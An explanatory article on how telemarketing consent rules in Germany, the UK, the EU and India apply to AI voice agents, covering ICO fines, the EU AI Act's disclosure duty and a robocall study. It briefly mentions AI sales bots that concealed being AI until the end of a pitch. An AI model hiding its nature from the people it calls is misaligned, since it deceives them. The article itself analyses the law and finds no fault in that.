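Under section 7 of Germany's Act against Unfair Competition, a business needs a consumer's prior express consent to make any sales call, including live calls. The Federal Network Agency can fine violators up to €300,000. Since October 2021, businesses have also had to document each consent and keep the record for five years. On 11 August 2026, France replaced its opt-out list with a similar rule that exempts calls about an existing contract.

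In Germany, a company needs consumers' consent before making marketing calls to them, whether the caller is a salesperson or an AI agent. The company therefore can't avoid the requirement by arguing that its agent resembles a salesperson, or by having an employee open each call before handing it to the agent.

When a company calls other businesses, a live salesperson needs only presumed consent, which can exist if the business is likely to want the call, but an automatic calling machine needs express consent. A roofing supplier's employee might therefore be allowed to call a builder when the supplier's AI agent would not be.

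A drawback of the German rule is that it bars a local roofer from ringing 20 neighbours without consent, just as it bars a company from ringing 20,000 strangers. It also gives companies less reason to employ people to make calls, because if live and automated calls both need consent, a company that has obtained it will tend to use whichever is cheaper.

### The UK's rule on recorded matter

Regulation 19 of *The Privacy and Electronic Communications (EC Directive) Regulations 2003* requires consent for marketing "communications comprising recorded matter" made with an automated calling system. This means a system that can automatically start a series of calls and transmit "sounds which are not live speech".

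An AI agent's system probably meets that definition, but its replies may not be "recorded matter", since nobody recorded them before the call. Guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, does not resolve the problem, because an agent that composes its replies fits neither of the guidance's two categories well. *What are live direct marketing calls?* describes automated calls as ones in which a dialling system "plays a recorded message", and calls the alternative "live".

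If a court held that AI agents play no recorded matter, companies could use them to call most people who had not opted out. There are two good reasons to reject that reading. The UK wrote the regulations to implement the Directive, which does not mention recordings. Many agents also open with a fixed sentence, and a company that stores that sentence as audio plays a recording in every call.

People in the UK opt out of live sales calls through the Telephone Preference Service (TPS), a free register much like the US one. The ICO's *Birmingham-based pendant alarm company fined £100,000 for making unsolicited marketing calls* (2026) explains that joining the TPS does not cancel permission already given to a particular company. Stricter rules apply to live calls about pensions and compensation claims.

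The UK sets a higher standard for consent than US courts do. According to the ICO's *Monetary Penalty Notice* (2025), consent to live calls does not cover automated ones, and consent to hear from unnamed "partners" is invalid. The second rule would invalidate many consent forms on US lead-generation sites. Because consent must be specific to the type of communication, someone who agreed to recorded messages also has a better argument in the UK that she did not agree to calls from an AI agent.

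The person's private understanding matters less. *“Consent” must be assessed objectively, says Court of Appeal*, from Information Rights and Wrongs, describes a 2026 ruling on a former problem gambler's claim against a betting company. Lord Justice Warby described the issue as whether consent "has a subjective aspect", and the court held that it does not. A customer who said "yeah, sure" to an agent's clear question would therefore struggle to argue later that she had been thinking of something else.

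The table compares the tests. The answers about AI agents are inferences, because no court appears to have applied these rules to one.

| Sales call to a consumer | EU Directive | Abandoned EU proposal | UK | Germany |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recorded message | Consent | Consent | Consent | Consent |
| Soundboard with a human operator | Disputable | Consent | Consent, on the ICO's 2025 reading | Consent |
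| AI agent throughout | Consent | Probably consent | Probably consent | Consent |
| Human greeting, then an AI agent | Disputable | Probably consent | Probably consent | Consent |
| Salesperson dialling by hand | Each country chooses | Each country chooses | Opt-out for most products | Consent |

All four rules cover only marketing calls. None of them would stop Ruth's bank from having an AI agent call her about missed payments without her consent, although data protection law would still restrict how the bank used her information. The TCPA is stricter about informational calls.

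### Enforcement in the UK

The ICO's recent robocall cases concern soundboard, which it calls avatar software. In 2025 it fined Home Improvement Marketing (HIM) £300,000 for 2,449,380 calls made over one summer. The ICO's *Warning over robo calls as energy firms fined half a million pounds* (2025) explains that the operators were abroad but gave people the impression they were talking to someone in the UK. The ICO also fined Green Spark Energy, which had shared a director with HIM, £250,000. That company was responsible for another 9,587,050 such calls, according to the ICO's *Green Spark Energy Ltd* (2025).

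The ICO applied regulation 19 even though humans operated the software and its replies depended on what people said. This resembles the FCC's soundboard ruling and is a useful precedent for rejecting the defence that a call is conversational. But HIM did not respond to the ICO's provisional findings, so nobody contested them.

In a later case, *Thermotech Wall and Loft Surveys Ltd* (2026), the ICO counted 575,062 calls to numbers on the TPS register. Many used avatar software, but the ICO pursued them as calls to people who had opted out. This may have been easier to prove, since an investigator can compare call records with the register without establishing what each person heard.

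Like the US registry, the TPS does little to stop a determined caller. The ICO's *Two home improvement companies fined £370,000 for nuisance calls targeting vulnerable people* (2026) quotes messages in which the director and an overseas call centre discussed a plan to "use TPS data until we get pinged and then close and repeat".

HIM's records allow a rough estimate of whether the fines deter anyone. The company agreed to pay its call centre £20 per lead, or £5,500 for 275 leads in one week. If that week was typical, the summer's calls cost about £73,000, or 3 pence each. The fine was equivalent to 12 pence a call, which would make such a campaign unattractive if companies knew they would have to pay it.

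The UK usually can't make companies pay their fines for illegal marketing calls. Decision Marketing's *Legitimate firms face double whammy from robo-calls* reports a marketing agency's count of 63 companies fined a total of £7.1 million between 2021 and 2025, and an estimate that only 23 percent of penalties are collected. At that rate, a company in HIM's position could expect to pay about 3 pence a call if the ICO caught it. Private lawsuits add little because UK law sets no fixed award like the TCPA's $500.

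Wise (2026) reported in *Complaints about ‘robo calls’ using automated voice triple in three months* that in October 2026 the ICO was investigating a rise in automated nuisance calls after complaints tripled in three months. Some of the calls were attempts to trick people into joining WhatsApp groups.

AI agents would make automated marketing calls harder to report. In 2025, the ICO advised people to listen for pauses before replies, irrelevant answers and a conversation that always returns to the script, but a good AI agent has few of these faults.

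The ICO does not appear to have decided how regulation 19 applies to AI agents. On 8 October 2026, its director of technology regulation, Richard Nevinson, said that the autonomy of AI agents "is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Heaton, 2026, *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*). He was talking about agents in general, and the ICO was collecting evidence about them until 20 November.

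### The EU's duty to disclose AI

The EU's AI Act deals separately with people who mistake software for a human. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that people know they are dealing with an AI. People must be told no later than the first interaction, so a seller could not wait until the end of its pitch to disclose this, as some of the bots did in the experiment by Luo and colleagues.

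The duty applies no matter who placed the call, so it covers AI agents that answer the phone, which the FCC's 2024 proposal did not. It falls on the agent's provider, not on every business that uses the agent. This makes sense because one provider can build the disclosure into calls for thousands of customers. A business that uses a realistic clone of a person's voice must itself disclose that the audio is artificial.

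An exception applies if the use of AI would be obvious to a reasonably observant person, so a crude synthetic voice might need no announcement. The exception is risky for sales calls because a voice that sounds obviously artificial to its designers may not sound that way to someone who is elderly or distracted.

Under EU law, a voice agent that discloses that it is AI still needs prior consent to make a sales call. But the AI Act does not require the earlier consent form to mention AI, so a person may first learn that the caller is software when she answers.

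### India's registry of preferences and consents

India's system lets people register many preferences that the US registry does not. Under 2018 regulations from the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI), people can block all promotional calls and texts, or choose which to block by subject, day, time and type of contact. Robocalls are a separate type, so someone could accept live calls about property but refuse automated ones. The basic rule is still opt-out, because businesses may contact people who have registered no preference.

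Telephone companies also record consents in a shared digital ledger. A business asks for permission through the system, and the person accepts or refuses. Acceptance overrides her general preferences for that business until she revokes it. Under 2025 amendments, the business must wait 90 days after a revocation before asking again.

The ledger is an attractive model for AI agents, which could check it before every call and record a refusal during the call. A seller could not rely on a consent form that only it had seen. But the ledger does not record whether a person has agreed to a particular sales tactic or to the use of her calls for training.

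The consent ledger has been slow to develop. Businesses kept relying on permissions gathered through paper forms and websites, which telephone companies could not check. In June 2023, TRAI ordered the companies to build the digital consent system, but two years later a pilot with banks was only beginning.

Many unwanted calls also came from unregistered telemarketers using ordinary telephone numbers. In August 2024 TRAI ordered telephone companies to disconnect them. It reported that complaints about unregistered callers fell 20 percent, from about 189,000 that month to 151,000 in October. The drop covers only two months and followed a campaign to disconnect callers, so it is not evidence that the preferences or the ledger worked.

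### Robocalls in 65 countries

If strict consent rules prevent unwanted calls, countries that have them should receive fewer. *Robocalls*, a 2026 study of spam and fraud calls by researchers at the communications company Infobip, provides the broadest comparison so far. The researchers monitored more than 100,000 unused phone numbers between June 2025 and February 2026, with breaks totalling almost three months.

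For most of the analysis, the researchers' system rejected every call and recorded the time, the caller's number and the number called. To exclude misdialled calls, they kept only callers whose number appeared at least twice.

| | United States | 64 other countries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Numbers available on an average day | 12,006 | 101,738 |
| Calls kept for analysis | 8,314,813 | 432,538 |
| Calls per available number | 692.6 | 4.25 |
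| Different numbers called | 240,163 | 9,656 |

An available US number received about 163 times as many calls as one elsewhere. The US also requires consent, so a consent rule alone is not enough to keep the number of calls low.

The size of the gap is less certain. The US figure is about 82 calls a month, roughly six times the average of 13 robocalls that Americans received in April 2026. The calls also reached 20 times as many different US phone numbers as were available on an average day. This suggests that the US numbers changed hands often, so some callers may have been trying to reach previous holders. Phone numbers elsewhere seem to have changed hands much less often.

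The researchers attribute the worldwide problem to cheap calls, false caller ID, AI voices and the difficulty of prosecuting callers abroad. These factors exist in many countries, so they do not explain why the US receives so many more calls. The study also cannot isolate the effect of consent rules, because it groups the other 64 countries together, and their laws range from opt-out to the German rule.

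Language may explain part of the gap, since a caller with an English script can reach a very large market in the US. Of the non-US recordings with enough speech to analyse, 59 percent were in English. British numbers received half of the calls outside the US, despite the UK's consent rule, but that share means little without knowing how many of the monitored numbers were British.

Telephone companies' practices also differ. Since 19 November 2025, Italian telephone companies have blocked an average of 7.5 million calls a day from abroad that display Italian numbers. The researchers would never have received a call blocked in this way. The price of calling each country also matters, and the study does not adjust for it.

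Many of the callers were also probably criminals, who would ignore a consent rule. The researchers answered some calls with a warning that they were recording, and used a language model to sort the transcripts. It classed only 16 percent of the US calls and 7 percent of the non-US calls as business and marketing. Outside the US, the largest group of similar messages consisted of threats in Hindi about unpaid loans.

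Changes in the law would provide a better test than differences between countries. Researchers could monitor phone numbers in France before and after its August 2026 move to opt-in, and compare them with numbers in French-speaking Belgium, where people still have to opt out of live sales calls. The language would be the same, and any steady difference in prices or blocking would cancel out. The researchers would also have to answer calls without playing a warning, because call volumes sometimes fell by 90% when their system began playing one.
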